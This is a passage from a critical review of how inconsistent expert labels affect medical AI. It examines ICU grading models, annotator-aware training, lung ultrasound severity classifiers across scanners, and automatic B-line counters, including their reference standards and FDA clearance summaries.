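*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* tested more directly how labellers' habits pass to models, though with patient records rather than images. Sylolypavan and colleagues used labels from 11 intensive care consultants in Glasgow, who had each graded the same 60 records from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable). The records listed the doses of two drugs, the oxygen supplied to the patient, the oxygen level in the blood, blood pressure and heart rate.

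The researchers trained one model on each consultant's grades. They applied all 11 models to 2,600 records from an intensive care unit in Bern, half from the hour before a patient left the unit alive and half from the hour before a patient died. The average Cohen's kappa between two models was 0.255, and individual pairs ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. Agreement was lower for patients about to leave alive (0.21) than for those about to die (0.28).

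A consultant's grading habits can carry over to new patients through a model. One consultant gave grade E to 10.0% of the Glasgow records, and another gave it to 1.7%. In Bern, their models gave grade E to 11.2% and 1.5% of the records, respectively. Each model reproduced its own consultant's grades comparatively well, but the kappa between the two models was only 0.27.

Some of the disagreement between the models reflects slips rather than lasting habits. Sixty records spread over five grades are far too few for slips to average out, and 1.7% of 60 is a single record. The consultants also did not grade any records twice, so nobody can tell how much of the variation each would have shown when regrading the same records. With thousands of records per consultant, the models would probably have agreed better, though not perfectly.

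Sylolypavan and colleagues also trained a model on the majority vote of all 11 consultants, and it reached an F1 of only 0.254. They got 0.438 when they used only the consultants whose grades a model could reproduce well. They conclude that researchers should check how "learnable" each expert's labels are before seeking a consensus. But this selects for consistency rather than correctness, since a consultant who graded every patient by heart rate alone would be highly learnable.

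The scoring makes the improvement harder to interpret. A model's grade counted as correct only if it was A for a patient who left alive or E for one who died, and the consultants had never been asked to predict either outcome. This version of F1 is the share of correct grades, so a program that gave every patient an A would have scored 0.50. The selected consultants' model may have done better mainly because it gave the extreme grades more often. The kappas are more useful here because they compare the models with each other and don't depend on this scoring.

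Researchers could run a small version of this experiment with the Boston crowdsourcing data, for which six experts labelled the same 393 clips.

### Training that takes the labeller into account

If models learn their annotators' habits, one remedy is to record who gave each label and estimate each annotator's errors during training. Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, do this by estimating a table of error rates for each annotator, like Dawid and Skene's, together with the classifier. The classifier estimates the probability of each true category, and the annotator's table converts these probabilities into a prediction of that annotator's label. The loss compares this prediction with the label the annotator actually gave.

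For example, suppose the classifier gives a 90% probability that a clip contains B-lines. A cautious reader reports B-lines in 70% of clips that have them and in 5% of clips that don't. The predicted probability that this reader will answer "B-lines" is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 63.5%. If the reader answers "none", the classifier's estimate should change less than it would if a reader who rarely misses B-lines gave the same answer.

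This loss alone doesn't have a unique solution, because a poor classifier combined with suitable error tables can predict the annotators' answers as well as a good one. Tanno and colleagues therefore add a penalty that favours tables with as much error as the labels allow, which leaves the classifier to represent the true categories. They prove that this finds the right tables if the classifier's predictions match the annotators' answers exactly and the annotators, taken together, are right often enough in every category.

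The method did well on ordinary photographs labelled by four simulated annotators, who were right only 45% of the time on average. When every annotator labelled every picture, the classifier reached 81% accuracy, compared with 52% for a standard network trained on the majority vote. When each picture had only one label, the classifier reached 78% and the standard network 36%.

Tanno and colleagues also tested their method on 240,000 heart ultrasound images, which the classifier had to sort into six standard views. Six sonographers and two non-experts labelled the images. The method distinguished the non-experts from the sonographers and was more accurate than the alternatives. However, the reference standard included only images on which three more experienced sonographers agreed, so the test probably left out the most ambiguous images.

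The method assumes that each image has one true answer. Like Dawid and Skene's, it also assumes that an annotator's errors depend only on the image's true category. In the two-hospital example, if three B-lines is the right threshold, hospital B's readers wrongly call 100 of their 700 negative clips positive. Their table would give an error rate of 14% for every negative clip, but the true rate is 100% for clips with two B-lines and zero for the rest. The labels also contain no information about which threshold is better for treating patients.

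Nichyporuk and colleagues avoid that question by letting the user choose whose style to follow. Their network has a small set of adjustable numbers for each source of labels and shares all the others. To add a new trial, they adjusted only the small set, using ten labelled scans. This raised the Dice score to 0.83, from 0.81 with the closest existing style. A hospital could adapt a B-line classifier to its own rules in a similar way. The classifier would then agree more with local doctors, but two hospitals that did this could get different answers for the same clip.

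Disagreement may also contain information about the patient. Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh (2025), in *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?*, found that how closely annotators agreed on a skin lesion's outline was associated with whether the lesion was malignant. Training networks to predict this agreement along with the diagnosis improved balanced accuracy by 4.2% on average. Lung ultrasound readers disagree most about mild and intermediate findings, so their disagreement might be similarly useful, but testing this would require a dataset that keeps more than one final label per clip.

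### Letting the program decline to answer

A program can also abstain on clips it is likely to get wrong. Lucassen and colleagues combined their best clip, frame and localisation networks and accepted an answer only when all three agreed on whether a video contained B-lines. The networks agreed on 81.1% of the test videos (about 249 of 307). F1 was 0.955 on these videos, compared with 0.898 on all the test videos when the majority of the three networks decided. Both scores were calculated per video, not per point, using the two experts' joint decision as the reference standard.

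By a rough estimate, the majority vote was wrong on about 40% of the 58 videos on which the networks disagreed. This assumes that B-lines were as common in those videos as in the other 249, and that precision was close to recall. The vote would then have made about 35 errors on all 307 videos and 12 on the 249, leaving about 23 among the 58. Because the majority answer on those 58 was only a little better than a coin toss, disagreement between the networks seems to be a good warning sign.

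A doctor would still have to read the videos that got no answer, and these are likely to include many of the clips on which doctors disagree. At this rate, an examination with 12 chest positions would have an average of 2.3 without a result. If the missing results were independent of each other, only 8% of examinations would be complete, but difficult videos probably cluster in certain patients, which would leave more examinations complete.

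Agreement between the three networks also can't reveal labelling habits that all three learned from the same experts. In the two-hospital example, a network that can't recognise the scanner gives clips with two B-lines a probability near 0.5, which a program could use as a reason to abstain. But three networks that have learned to recognise the scanner would all give the same confident answer.

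## Two severity classifiers tested on four scanners in Italy and Spain

Muñoz and colleagues tested two programs on 2,219 clips from COVID-19 patients in Italian and Spanish hospitals, under more varied conditions than in the test of the BEDLUS detector. Experts with more than ten years' experience in chest ultrasound had graded every clip from 0 to 3 using the pleural-line version of the score. The researchers came from the two groups that had built the programs, one in Trento and one in Madrid.

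The Italian set has 1,530 clips from 113 examinations of 83 patients. Operators used three scanners and several kinds of probe, with imaging depths from 5 to 30 cm. The Spanish set has 689 clips from 30 patients, all recorded on one scanner, UltraCOV, with fixed settings and probe positions. Operators scanned the Spanish patients in two probe orientations, which gave 59 examinations.

### From single frames to a grade for the clip

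Both programs grade one frame at a time. The classification model, from Trento, is a neural network that grades the whole image. Its developers trained it on 58,924 images from several scanners. The segmentation model, from Madrid, outlines vertical artefacts and consolidations, measures them and then applies the scoring rules, so a doctor can see which part of the image led to the grade. Its developers trained it on 9,159 images, all from the UltraCOV scanner.

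Clips in the study average 165 frames, and the frames in a clip rarely all get the same grade. Muñoz and colleagues gave each clip the highest grade that appeared in at least 1% of its frames. For example, if a classifier grades 160 of 165 frames as 0, three as 1 and two as 3, the clip gets a 3, because two frames are 1.2% of the total.

The rule imitates clinicians, who grade a clip by its worst finding, but this makes the result sensitive to stray errors. If a program wrongly graded 1% of frames as 3, at random, about half of all 165-frame clips would contain at least two such frames and get a 3. With a threshold of 5% of frames, almost none would. Real errors tend to occur in neighbouring frames, so they would affect fewer clips than this, but Muñoz and colleagues acknowledge the risk and suggest adapting the threshold to image quality.

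They chose a 1% threshold after trying every threshold from 1% to 100% on the test clips. This probably inflated the results for single clips only slightly, since the segmentation model matched the experts on 46% of Italian clips at 1% and on 48% at its best threshold, 4%.

Other teams combine frames differently. Khan, Afrakhteh and colleagues (2023) developed the classification model in *Benchmark methodological approach for the application of artificial intelligence to lung ultrasound*. They used a method based on cross-correlation and reported 59.5% agreement with clinicians on videos. Muñoz and colleagues got 53% with the same model and the 1% rule on the Italian set. The two tests may not have used the same clips, so the rule may not explain the difference. Still, two products that contain the same network but combine frames differently can give different grades to a clip in which B-lines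 merge in 3% of frames.

### Agreement with experts on each scanner

The table shows how often each program gave exactly the experts' grade, and its quadratic-weighted kappa with them.

| Scanner | Classification model: same grade | Classification model: kappa | Segmentation model: same grade | Segmentation model: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esaote MyLab50 (Italy) | 52% | 0.62 | 46% | 0.59 |
| ATL Cerbero (Italy) | 42% | 0.31 | 35% | 0.16 |
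| Philips iU22 (Italy) | 72% | 0.34 | 52% | 0.55 |
| UltraCOV (Spain) | 55% | 0.66 | 71% | 0.79 |

Both programs did worst on the Cerbero, which Muñoz and colleagues attribute to its poorer images. The classification model's training data included images from a Cerbero, so a lack of familiar examples can't be the whole reason. Poor images may also have made the experts' own grades less reliable. The study doesn't report agreement between experts for each scanner, so it's unclear how much of the drop is due to errors by the programs.

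On the Philips scanner, the classification model matched the experts' grade more often than the segmentation model (72% against 52%), but its kappa was much lower, at 0.34. This may be the kappa paradox again, in which a few errors of two or three grades lower kappa sharply because one grade is very common. Muñoz and colleagues regard the low kappa as a failure and attribute it to the shape of the images. The classification model uses a cropped image in its original proportions, and the Philips images cover a greater depth. The segmentation model first converts the fan-shaped image to a standard rectangle, so the width of the fan matters less.

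Muñoz and colleagues also report accuracy with some tolerance, to allow for differences between human readers. The programs score 86–92% if an answer one grade away counts as correct, and 97–98% if an answer two grades away also counts. The two-grade tolerance is too wide to be informative. No grade is more than two steps from 1, so a program that gave every clip a 1 would score 100%.

### Mild findings are hard for programs too

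Like the reader panels, the programs were weaker in the middle of the scale, according to the per-grade results published by Muñoz and colleagues. The table gives each program's recall for clips at each expert grade.

| Expert grade | Classification model, Italy | Segmentation model, Italy | Classification model, Spain | Segmentation model, Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 54% | 69% | 87% |
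| 1 | 5% | 31% | 39% | 35% |
| 2 | 59% | 28% | 29% | 35% |
| 3 | 59% | 74% | 54% | 82% |
| Average of the four | 51% | 47% | 48% | 60% |

Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the programs had trouble with grade 1 because the experts' labels were ambiguous. This is plausible for most of the results in the table, since the LESSON experts also did worst on grade 1. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain a recall of 5%, because the segmentation model reached 31% on the same clips.

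The classification model rarely assigned grade 1. The published precision and recall imply that it gave this grade to about 4% of the Italian clips, while the experts gave it to about 20%. Training on inconsistent labels could cause this. If readers label 40% of mild-looking frames as grade 0, 30% as grade 1 and 30% as grade 2, a network that learns these shares and returns the most likely grade will label every such frame as grade 0.

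### Two programs, two answers

A hospital that uses one program for every clip removes the differences between its own readers, but it may still disagree with a hospital that uses a different program. Muñoz and colleagues compared the programs' answers with each other and with the experts' answers.

| Agreement between the two programs | Italian set | Spanish set |
|---|---|---|
| Same grade for a clip | 49% | 50% |
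| Weighted kappa for clips | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Examination totals within 10 points | 83% | 86% |
| Same risk or severity group | 83% | 56% |

The figures in the last row are not comparable with each other, because the Italian examinations fall into two risk groups and the Spanish ones into four severity groups. The two programs put 56% of the Spanish examinations in the same group, so 26 of the 59 would change severity group if the hospital changed its software. On clips from the UltraCOV, each program agreed better with the experts (0.66 and 0.79) than with the other program (0.52), so their errors there were evidently rather different.

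Some of the disagreement is systematic. The published precision and recall imply that the classification model's average total for an Italian examination was between four and five points lower than the segmentation model's. A patient who moved from a hospital using the classification model to one using the segmentation model could therefore seem to get worse without any change in the lungs. A fixed correction would remove the average difference but not the disagreements over individual clips.

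In *Human‐to‐AI Interrater Agreement for Lung Ultrasound Scoring in COVID‐19 Patients* (Fatima, Mento and colleagues, 2023), six people graded 1,035 videos from 59 patients, and a program scored the same videos. Fleiss' kappa was 0.464 between the human readers and 0.404 between the program and the readers. For the patients' risk groups, the corresponding figures were 0.505 and 0.506.

These kappas are unweighted, so they are not comparable with 0.61 and 0.52. The two programs agreed on 49% of the Italian clips, and chance agreement was about 25%, which gives an unweighted kappa of about 0.32. By this estimate, the two programs agreed with each other less than Fatima and colleagues' six readers did. The comparison is only approximate because the clips were different, but it does not support the idea that automated scores will be consistent across hospitals simply because each program is consistent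 with itself.

Fatima and colleagues conclude that their program's results are comparable with those of human readers. This is fair for risk groups but slightly generous for single videos, where the confidence intervals do not overlap. Matching human readers is also a modest standard. A program that always gave the readers' most common answer would agree with them more often than they agree with one another, and this program did not reach that level.

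In the doctoral thesis *Development of Lung Ultrasound Quantitative Approaches and Automatic Semi-Quantitative Strategies*, Mento (2022) considers it unrealistic to expect 90–100% agreement between programs and human readers on videos or frames. Mento argues that programs can make the analysis more reproducible but can't remove subjectivity, because they are trained on clinicians' subjective labels.

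### When is an error acceptable?

Muñoz and colleagues add up the grades in each examination and accept the program's total if it is within 10 points of the experts' total. They took this tolerance from *Deep learning applied to lung ultrasound videos for scoring COVID-19 patients* (Mento, Perrone and colleagues, 2021), an early test of automated scoring in several hospitals.

Mento and colleagues used 1,488 videos from 82 patients in Rome and Pavia, none of which had served as training data. Hospital Healthcare reports that two clinicians scored each video independently and that the program graded 14% of grade 3 cases as grade 2. *AI can help stratify COVID-19 risk on lung ultrasound* (Ridley, 2021) reports that the researchers tried two ways of combining frames. One used only the grade of each frame and put 83.3% of patients in the same risk group as the experts did. The other also used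 the outlined areas and reached 86%, but the improvement was not significant.

An acceptable error can be as large as ten points, nearly a quarter of the 42-point scale, which is enough to change a patient's risk group. For the Italian examinations, Muñoz and colleagues count a total above 24 as high risk. If the experts give a patient 26 and the program gives 17, the nine-point error is acceptable even though it moves the patient from high risk to low risk. An acceptable error can change the group for any expert total from 15 to 34, but not for totals outside that range.

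The cutoff of 24 comes from Perrone, Soldati and colleagues, who found in *A New Lung Ultrasound Protocol Able to Predict Worsening in Patients Affected* that patients who scored above it had 5.67 times the odds of getting worse. The confidence interval runs from 1.29 to 24.8, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. If clinicians use the cutoff anyway, whether a patient scores above it matters more to the patient than the exact total.

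At its best threshold for each measure, the segmentation model gave an acceptable total (within 10 points) for 88.5% of the Italian examinations (threshold of 2% of frames), but the right risk group for only 76.1% (threshold of 1%). With the 1% threshold for both measures, 14 of the 113 totals were more than 10 points off and 27 examinations were in the wrong risk group, so at least 13 examinations had an acceptable total but the wrong risk group.

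The classification model put 84.1% of the Italian examinations in the right group, a higher share than the segmentation model, because it misjudged only two low-risk examinations while the segmentation model misjudged 13. But it missed 16 of the 49 high-risk examinations, and the segmentation model missed 14. A hospital that wants to avoid sending home patients who will deteriorate might reasonably prefer the segmentation model despite its lower accuracy.

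The 10-point tolerance is even less demanding in the Spanish set, because the scale ends at 36 and many patients had low totals. The experts scored 44 of the 59 examinations at 18 or below. A program that ignored the images and always answered 10 would be within 10 points on all 44, so at least 75% of its totals would be acceptable. That is the baseline for judging the classification model's 96.6% and the segmentation model's 100%.

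The 20% tolerance from the LESSON study is much narrower. It allows a difference of about five points for a total of 26, which would exclude a result of 17, and two points for a total of 10. Even if 20% is too strict, a tolerance that grows with the score wouldn't accept an extra 10 points for a patient with nearly clear lungs.

Muñoz and colleagues argue that because these programs are meant to support prognosis, coming close to an expert's score is more valuable than matching it exactly. That is reasonable if a doctor reads the total as a rough indication of severity, but less convincing if the next step in care depends on a cutoff. "Right" here also means only that the program put the patient on the same side of the cutoff as the experts did. The study did not test whether patients in the high-risk group got worse more often.

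### The case for standardised recording

Muñoz and colleagues conclude that hospitals should standardise how they record clips. Both programs had higher kappas on the UltraCOV than on the Italian scanners, even though the classification model had not been trained on UltraCOV images. They argue that fixed settings and probe positions made the images uniform enough for both programs. They also recommend using training data from many scanners.

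The segmentation model's results can't support this argument, because 27 of the 30 Spanish patients also appear in its training data. The network may have recognised features of those patients' lungs. Muñoz and colleagues acknowledge this, yet they conclude that both programs "generalize effectively to patients and scanners excluded from the training phase". The Italian set is a better test of the segmentation model, and its kappa there was 0.58 overall and 0.16 on the Cerbero.

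The classification model offers a fairer comparison, but its kappa rose only slightly, from 0.63 on the Italian set to 0.66 on the Spanish one. It had already reached 0.62 on the Esaote without standardised settings. The Spanish set was also easier in one respect, since the published results imply that the experts gave a 1 or 2 to fewer than a third of its clips, compared with about half of the Italian ones. The model's average recall over the four grades, which is not affected by how common each grade is, fell slightly from 51% to 48%.

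The Italian and Spanish sets differ in patients, hospitals and scanners as well as in recording rules, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the rules. To isolate it, operators would have to record the same patients twice, once under the fixed protocol and once in their usual way. Standardised recording may still be a good idea, given how much clip length and probe type mattered in Turin.

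### Datasets that define the categories differently

The Italian and Spanish experts used the same four grades, but many public datasets don't share categories, which makes it hard to test a classifier on another team's data. *Hierarchy-Aware and Anatomy-Guided Learning for Lung Ultrasound Video Classification* describes a classifier trained on 1,886 Stanford videos labelled as healthy, B-lines, consolidations, or both. The researchers wanted to test it on the COVID-BLUeS dataset, which has severity grades from 0 to 3. A video labelled "B-lines" could have a grade of 1, 2 or 3 depending on how far the artefacts extend, so they adapted the model to new tasks, predicting severity and detecting COVID-19. Those experiments show that the network can learn another team's categories, but not whether its original classifications would be accurate at another hospital.

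The problem also affects pneumothorax detection. Programs that detect it usually look for lung sliding and treat its absence as a sign of pneumothorax, but two other signs do not fit this division well. Doctors regard a lung point, the place where sliding lung meets lung that doesn't slide, as strong evidence of a pneumothorax. A lung pulse, a small movement of the pleural line with each heartbeat but without sliding, suggests that there is no pneumothorax under the probe.

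Ishikawa (2026) collected 280 clips from 190 public videos for *External Benchmarking of Lung Ultrasound Models for Pneumothorax-Related Signs*. Of the clips, 149 show normal sliding, 64 show no sliding, 56 show a lung point and 11 show a lung pulse. Ishikawa notes that two earlier teams counted lung pulses as negative but treated lung points differently. Wu and colleagues left lung points out, while Qiang and colleagues counted them as positive, so applying their rules to Ishikawa's clips gives quite different test sets.

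| Rule | Lung point | Lung pulse | Positive clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Left out | Negative | 64 of 224 (29%) |
| Qiang and colleagues | Positive | Negative | 120 of 280 (43%) |
| Ishikawa's two-category test | Left out | Left out | 64 of 213 (30%) |

A program that followed Qiang and colleagues' rule perfectly would label all 56 lung points positive. If a program were trained only to separate sliding from no sliding, neither label would be correct for a lung point, because the clip shows both. Comparing two published accuracies is therefore risky even when both are reported for detecting pneumothorax.

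Ishikawa also trained a classifier on 48 clips that another team had collected from patients after chest surgery. Its AUC was 0.96 on held-out clips from that collection and 0.71 on the public videos. All 48 clips came from linear probes, but restricting the public videos to linear-probe clips raised the AUC only to 0.72, so the type of probe was not the main reason for the drop. Forty-eight clips is a very small training set, and a classifier trained on more clips from the same hospital might have transferred better.

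For the lung points and pulses, Ishikawa used different models, trained mainly on the public videos. On average, they assigned a 50% probability of "absent" to clips without sliding, 31% to lung points, 19% to normal sliding and 14% to lung pulses. By a strict definition, a lung pulse has no sliding, but the models scored it like normal lung, presumably because the pleural line moves. Ishikawa calls this a structural blind spot. With only 11 clips, the evidence is weak, although the difference from clips without sliding was statistically significant.

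The labels in this benchmark came from the videos' titles, captions, narration and descriptions, or from works that cited the videos. Ishikawa did not ask doctors to read the clips again, because doctors agree only moderately about lung sliding. This avoids new disagreement, but it leaves each label to whoever described the video. Some of these people may have known the final diagnosis, and others may have been just one more reader. Ishikawa also excluded clips with ambiguous or inconsistent descriptions, so the benchmark probably contains fewer borderline cases than an emergency department would.

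## An automatic B-line counter in a heart failure clinic

Some commercial scanners now count B-lines during the examination. In *Assessment of Point of Care Lung Ultrasound in the Ambulatory Heart Failure*, Golombeck and colleagues tested one of them, the handheld Butterfly IQ+, in a New York outpatient clinic in 2023. Two experts also counted the B-lines in the same clips. The experts often disagreed, and the researchers concluded that the automatic counter reduces variability. This is true in a narrow sense, but the study gives only limited evidence that the device's counts are correct.

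Three nurse practitioners who had never used lung ultrasound did the scanning. Each took two hours of online teaching from Butterfly and performed at least 30 supervised examinations. They scanned each of 75 patients once, at six chest positions. The experts, who had each interpreted more than 1,000 examinations, counted B-lines from the stored clips without seeing clinical data. A patient was positive if the counts from the six positions totalled three or more.

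Images were acceptable in 66 of the 75 patients (88%). Of the other nine, the researchers excluded eight whose device result was negative and kept one whose device result was positive, which left 67 patients. Keeping one extra patient hardly matters, but the device's result affected which patients were included in its comparison with the experts.

### Rebuilding the table of answers

Golombeck and colleagues published percentages, not the full table of answers. The table below is a reconstruction from those percentages.

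| | Device positive | Device negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both experts positive | 14 | 23 | 37 |
| Only expert 1 positive | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Only expert 2 positive | 1 | 17 | 18 |
| Both experts negative | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 52 | 67 |

Both experts agreed with the device on 14 of the 15 patients it called positive (93%), and at least one agreed on all 15. Of the 52 patients the device called negative, both experts agreed on 10 (19%) and at least one agreed on 29 (56%), so both must have called the other 23 positive. Expert 1 called 25 of the 52 positive (48%) and expert 2 called 40 (77%), so 2 patients were called positive by expert 1 alone and 17 by expert 2 alone. The experts' overall rates of agreement with the device, 61.2% for expert 1 and 40.3% for expert 2, imply that expert 1 missed the one device-positive patient on whom the experts disagreed.

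In total, expert 1 called 39 patients positive and expert 2 called 55. They agreed on 47 of 67 patients (70%). The reconstructed table gives a Gwet's AC1 of 0.49, which matches the published value. This is a good check because the reconstruction did not use that value. Cohen's kappa for the same answers is lower, at about 0.33, because its estimate of chance agreement is higher (0.55, compared with 0.42).

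The experts disagreed on 20 patients, and in 18 of these cases expert 2 answered "positive" and expert 1 "negative". If each expert had been equally likely to give the positive answer, a split this uneven would occur about four times in 10,000. Most of the disagreement therefore came from a consistent difference in how readily the two experts counted B-lines, and a short calibration session might have reduced it.

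The cutoff also meant that small differences in the count could change a patient's result. By the device's count, the median patient had 0.5 B-lines over all six positions, and the median positive patient had four. If an expert saw one more B-line than the device at three of the six positions, any patient who was negative by the device's count would be positive by the expert's.

### The device as the reference standard

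Golombeck and colleagues treated the device's result as correct, so they reported the experts' rates of agreement with it as "accuracy". They could equally have treated the experts' shared answer as correct, in which case the same data suggest that the device misses most positive examinations. Among the 47 patients on whom the experts agreed, the device identified all ten negatives but only 14 of the 37 positives (38%).

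The experts agreed with each other more than either agreed with the device. Kappa was 0.33 between the experts, 0.29 between expert 1 and the device, and 0.12 between expert 2 and the device. Both experts may have overcounted, so these results don't prove the device wrong. A third expert, who settled disagreements about image quality in 64 of the 450 zones, could also have counted the B-lines, but the researchers did not use a third count.

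The device is an odd choice of standard for assessing experts in the New York study, because Butterfly had tested the device itself against experts. In the clearance summary published by the FDA (2023), the company calls the counts of its expert annotators the "ground truth" and concludes that its counter is not inferior to them.

Butterfly's annotators may still have been more consistent than the two experts in New York, because they shared a counting rule. The company told them to use the "instant percent" method to find the maximum number of B-lines in a clip. According to AuntMinnie's *Butterfly Network launches Auto B-line Counter*, this method counts separate B-lines and converts merged ones into a number based on how much of the space between the ribs they fill. Golombeck and colleagues do not report which rule their experts followed. If the device counts the B-lines visible at one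 moment, as the method's name suggests, an expert who counts every one that appears during a clip would reach a higher total without making a mistake.

Replacing both experts with any fixed program would end the variability between them, whether or not its counts were right. Having expert 1 read every scan would also end it, though that expert's own readings might be inconsistent. The choice would greatly affect the share of patients with a positive scan, which would be 22% with the device, 58% with expert 1 and 82% with expert 2.

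### Clinical evidence for the device's count

The study also collected evidence that did not depend on reading clips. Before each scan, the nurse practitioners did a physical examination and judged that eight of the 15 device-positive patients and four of the 52 device-negative ones were carrying too much fluid (P = 0.0003). Every patient in whom the device counted six or more B-lines needed more diuretic treatment, and the patient with the most, 15, was the only one who went into hospital for intravenous diuretics. The practitioners did not know the counts when they made these decisions. High counts from the device therefore seem to reflect real congestion.

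The other measures gave weaker evidence. Device-positive patients were not significantly more likely to have gained weight, have raised NT-proBNP (a blood marker of strain on the heart) or have high pressure in the artery to the lungs. Many values were missing, and only 18 of the analysed patients had a pressure reading. Patients with at least one abnormal measure were more often device-positive, but those measures included the physical examination.

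Golombeck and colleagues published these comparisons only for the device, but their totals put bounds on the experts' performance. Only 12 of the 67 patients had too much fluid on physical examination.

| | Positive scans | Positive scans with too much fluid on examination | Negative scans among the 55 patients without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | 15 | 8 (53%) | 48 (87%) |
| Expert 1 | 39 | At most 12 (31%) | At most 28 (51%) |
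| Expert 2 | 55 | At most 12 (22%) | At most 12 (22%) |

This is the study's best evidence for the device. Measured against the physical examination, the device raised far fewer false alarms than either expert could have, but it missed four of the 12 patients with too much fluid.

But the practitioners recognised congestion in only about half of the device-positive patients, and the researchers take this as a sign that ultrasound detects mild congestion that a physical examination misses. If so, we can't conclude from a normal examination that the experts' extra positives were wrong.

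The most informative patients are the 23 whom both experts called positive and the device classified as negative. At least 19 of them had no excess fluid on examination, but they may have had mild congestion. The study did not follow patients over time, but researchers could compare these patients' later hospital admissions with those of the ten whom everyone called negative.

Golombeck and colleagues also point out that the device's 22% positive rate is consistent with earlier outpatient studies. However, they cite a more recent study of over 400 outpatients with heart failure in which the median was three B-lines. At least half of those patients would have been positive at the New York cutoff, a rate closer to expert 1's 58% than to the device's.

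Butterfly supported the work with a research grant. According to the researchers, the company had no role in the design, analysis or writing, but could review the combined data and comment on the manuscript. The grant is no reason to dismiss the results, but because the study treated the sponsor's product as the reference standard, it could report only the experts' errors.

### A counter that found eight times as many B-lines

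In Sweden, Labaf, Åhman-Persson and colleagues (2025) instead judged the software against experts' readings in *Performance of a point-of-care ultrasound platform for artificial intelligence-enabled assessment*. They studied 55 hospital patients, most of them with respiratory symptoms and about a third with heart failure. One examiner recorded clips of four to five seconds at 12 positions with a GE Venue GO scanner. Its Auto B-line tool reports the highest count in any frame, up to "five or more". Two experts sorted the same clips into four categories (0, 1–2, 3–4, and 5 or more B-lines) without seeing the software's results.

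The software counted 23.5 B-lines per patient, while the experts counted 2.8. The intraclass correlation for patients' totals was 0.92 between the experts but 0.28 between the software and the experts. The software reported five or more B-lines in 38% of zones, compared with 4% for the experts, and rarely reported a count between zero and five.

Labaf and colleagues looked for mistakes by the software rather than concluding, as the New York reasoning would have led them to, that two experts who agreed almost perfectly were both badly undercounting. In 81 zones the software had assessed the neighbouring space between the ribs, in six it had counted the ragged edge of a consolidation as B-lines, and in another six it had counted rib shadows as B-lines. These 93 zones are less than a third of the roughly 300 in which the software reported any B-lines, so most of the overcounting remains unexplained.

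The expert counts also had some clinical support. The experts counted an average of 4.6 B-lines in patients with too much fluid and 0.75 in patients with a normal fluid balance (P = 0.04). Labaf and colleagues do not report this comparison for the software.

The Swedish experts might still have had the kind of disagreements seen in New York despite their intraclass correlation of 0.92, because that measure can be high even when readers often differ by one B-line. The Swedish categories also grouped one B-line with two, so any disagreement between those counts would not have shown.

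Earlier results for GE's tool were better but uneven. In a product document, GE calls it highly reliable and comparable to experts' visual counting, citing a study by Short and colleagues. According to Labaf and colleagues, that study had four patients and an intraclass correlation of 0.79, while two later studies of the same software found values between 0.52 and 0.56. Other algorithms have matched experts more closely, including one cited by Nazarian and colleagues whose counts had an intraclass correlation of 0.84 with those of five experts.

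Automatic counting may also help beginners, even if it falls short of experts. *The diagnostic performance of automatic B-lines detection for evaluating pulmonary edema* compared it with manual assessment by novice emergency physicians. Sensitivity for fluid in the lungs was 95.6% with automatic counting and 82.7% without it, and specificity was 77.2% and 63.1%, respectively. The confidence intervals are narrower than the study's 64 patients would allow, so the researchers presumably counted individual scans or zones.

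### Scanning the same patients twice

A clinic that follows patients over time needs a count that stays the same when someone rescans an unchanged lung. Golombeck and colleagues scanned each patient once, so their study could not test this. A Croatian team, Pičuljan, Šustić and colleagues (2019), tested it in *Reliability of B-line quantification by different-level observers and a software algorithm*. They examined 40 ventilated intensive care patients twice, 15 to 30 minutes apart. The patients received no fluids, diuretics or significant drugs for the circulation in between.

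Three observers each scanned four chest positions and counted B-lines for ten seconds at each position. One had more than 15 years of experience, one had six months, and one had received 30 minutes of training. For the software's scans, bedside nurses operated the equipment and a physician guided the probe's position.

The software counted B-lines without a neural network. It added up the brightness along vertical lines in the image, smoothed the result to suppress noise and counted each remaining peak as a B-line. It then averaged the counts over ten seconds.

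| Who counted | Agreement between first and second scan | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.752 | 0.676–0.811 |
| Observer with over 15 years' experience | 0.723 | 0.641–0.788 |
| Observer with six months' experience | 0.622 | 0.518–0.707 |
| Newly trained observer | 0.648 | 0.549–0.729 |

The study measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference between the two counts to the value expected if the two scans were unrelated. The software's coefficient would be 1 if it counted the same stored clip twice. On new scans it was 0.752, so the average squared difference was about 25% of the value expected for unrelated scans, compared with 28% for the most experienced observer. The intervals overlap widely, so the study doesn't establish that the software was more repeatable than that observer.

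The software's remaining variation must have come from differences between the two scans, such as the angle of the probe, or from small changes in the lung.

The comparison was not entirely even. The observers may have remembered their first counts when they counted again half an hour later, which would make them look more consistent, whereas memory could not affect the software's counts. Different people also held the probe for the software's scans, and their technique may have been more or less steady than the observers'.

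The software had good repeatability but did not agree well with every observer. Its intraclass correlation was 0.71 with the most experienced observer but only 0.39 and 0.33 with the other two. Those two agreed much better with the experienced observer (0.66 and 0.56) than with the software. All three observers co-wrote the paper and describe the software as their own, so the 0.71 does not come from an independent test. Pičuljan and colleagues did not compare any of the counts with CT scans, and they acknowledge that B-lines have no gold standard.

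### What companies showed the FDA

The FDA cleared the American products after finding them "substantially equivalent" to devices already on the market. The manufacturers write the public summaries, which contain less detail than a research paper. The table covers BlineSlide, which detects B-lines but does not count them, and three versions of B-line counters.

| Product | Reference standard | Number of experts | Required agreement | Published result |
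|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philips Lumify, 2021 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | All criteria met, no figures |
| Butterfly, 2023 | Expert annotators' counts | Not stated | Not inferior to the annotators, no figure given | Criteria met, no figures |
| Philips Lumify with merged B-lines, 2023 | Majority of clinicians | Not stated | Lower confidence limit of 0.746 for detecting merged B-lines | Sensitivity 0.83, specificity 0.92; intraclass correlation for counts 0.91 |
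| BlineSlide, 2025 | Consensus of experts | Two or more | Not stated | Sensitivity 0.91, specificity 0.84 |

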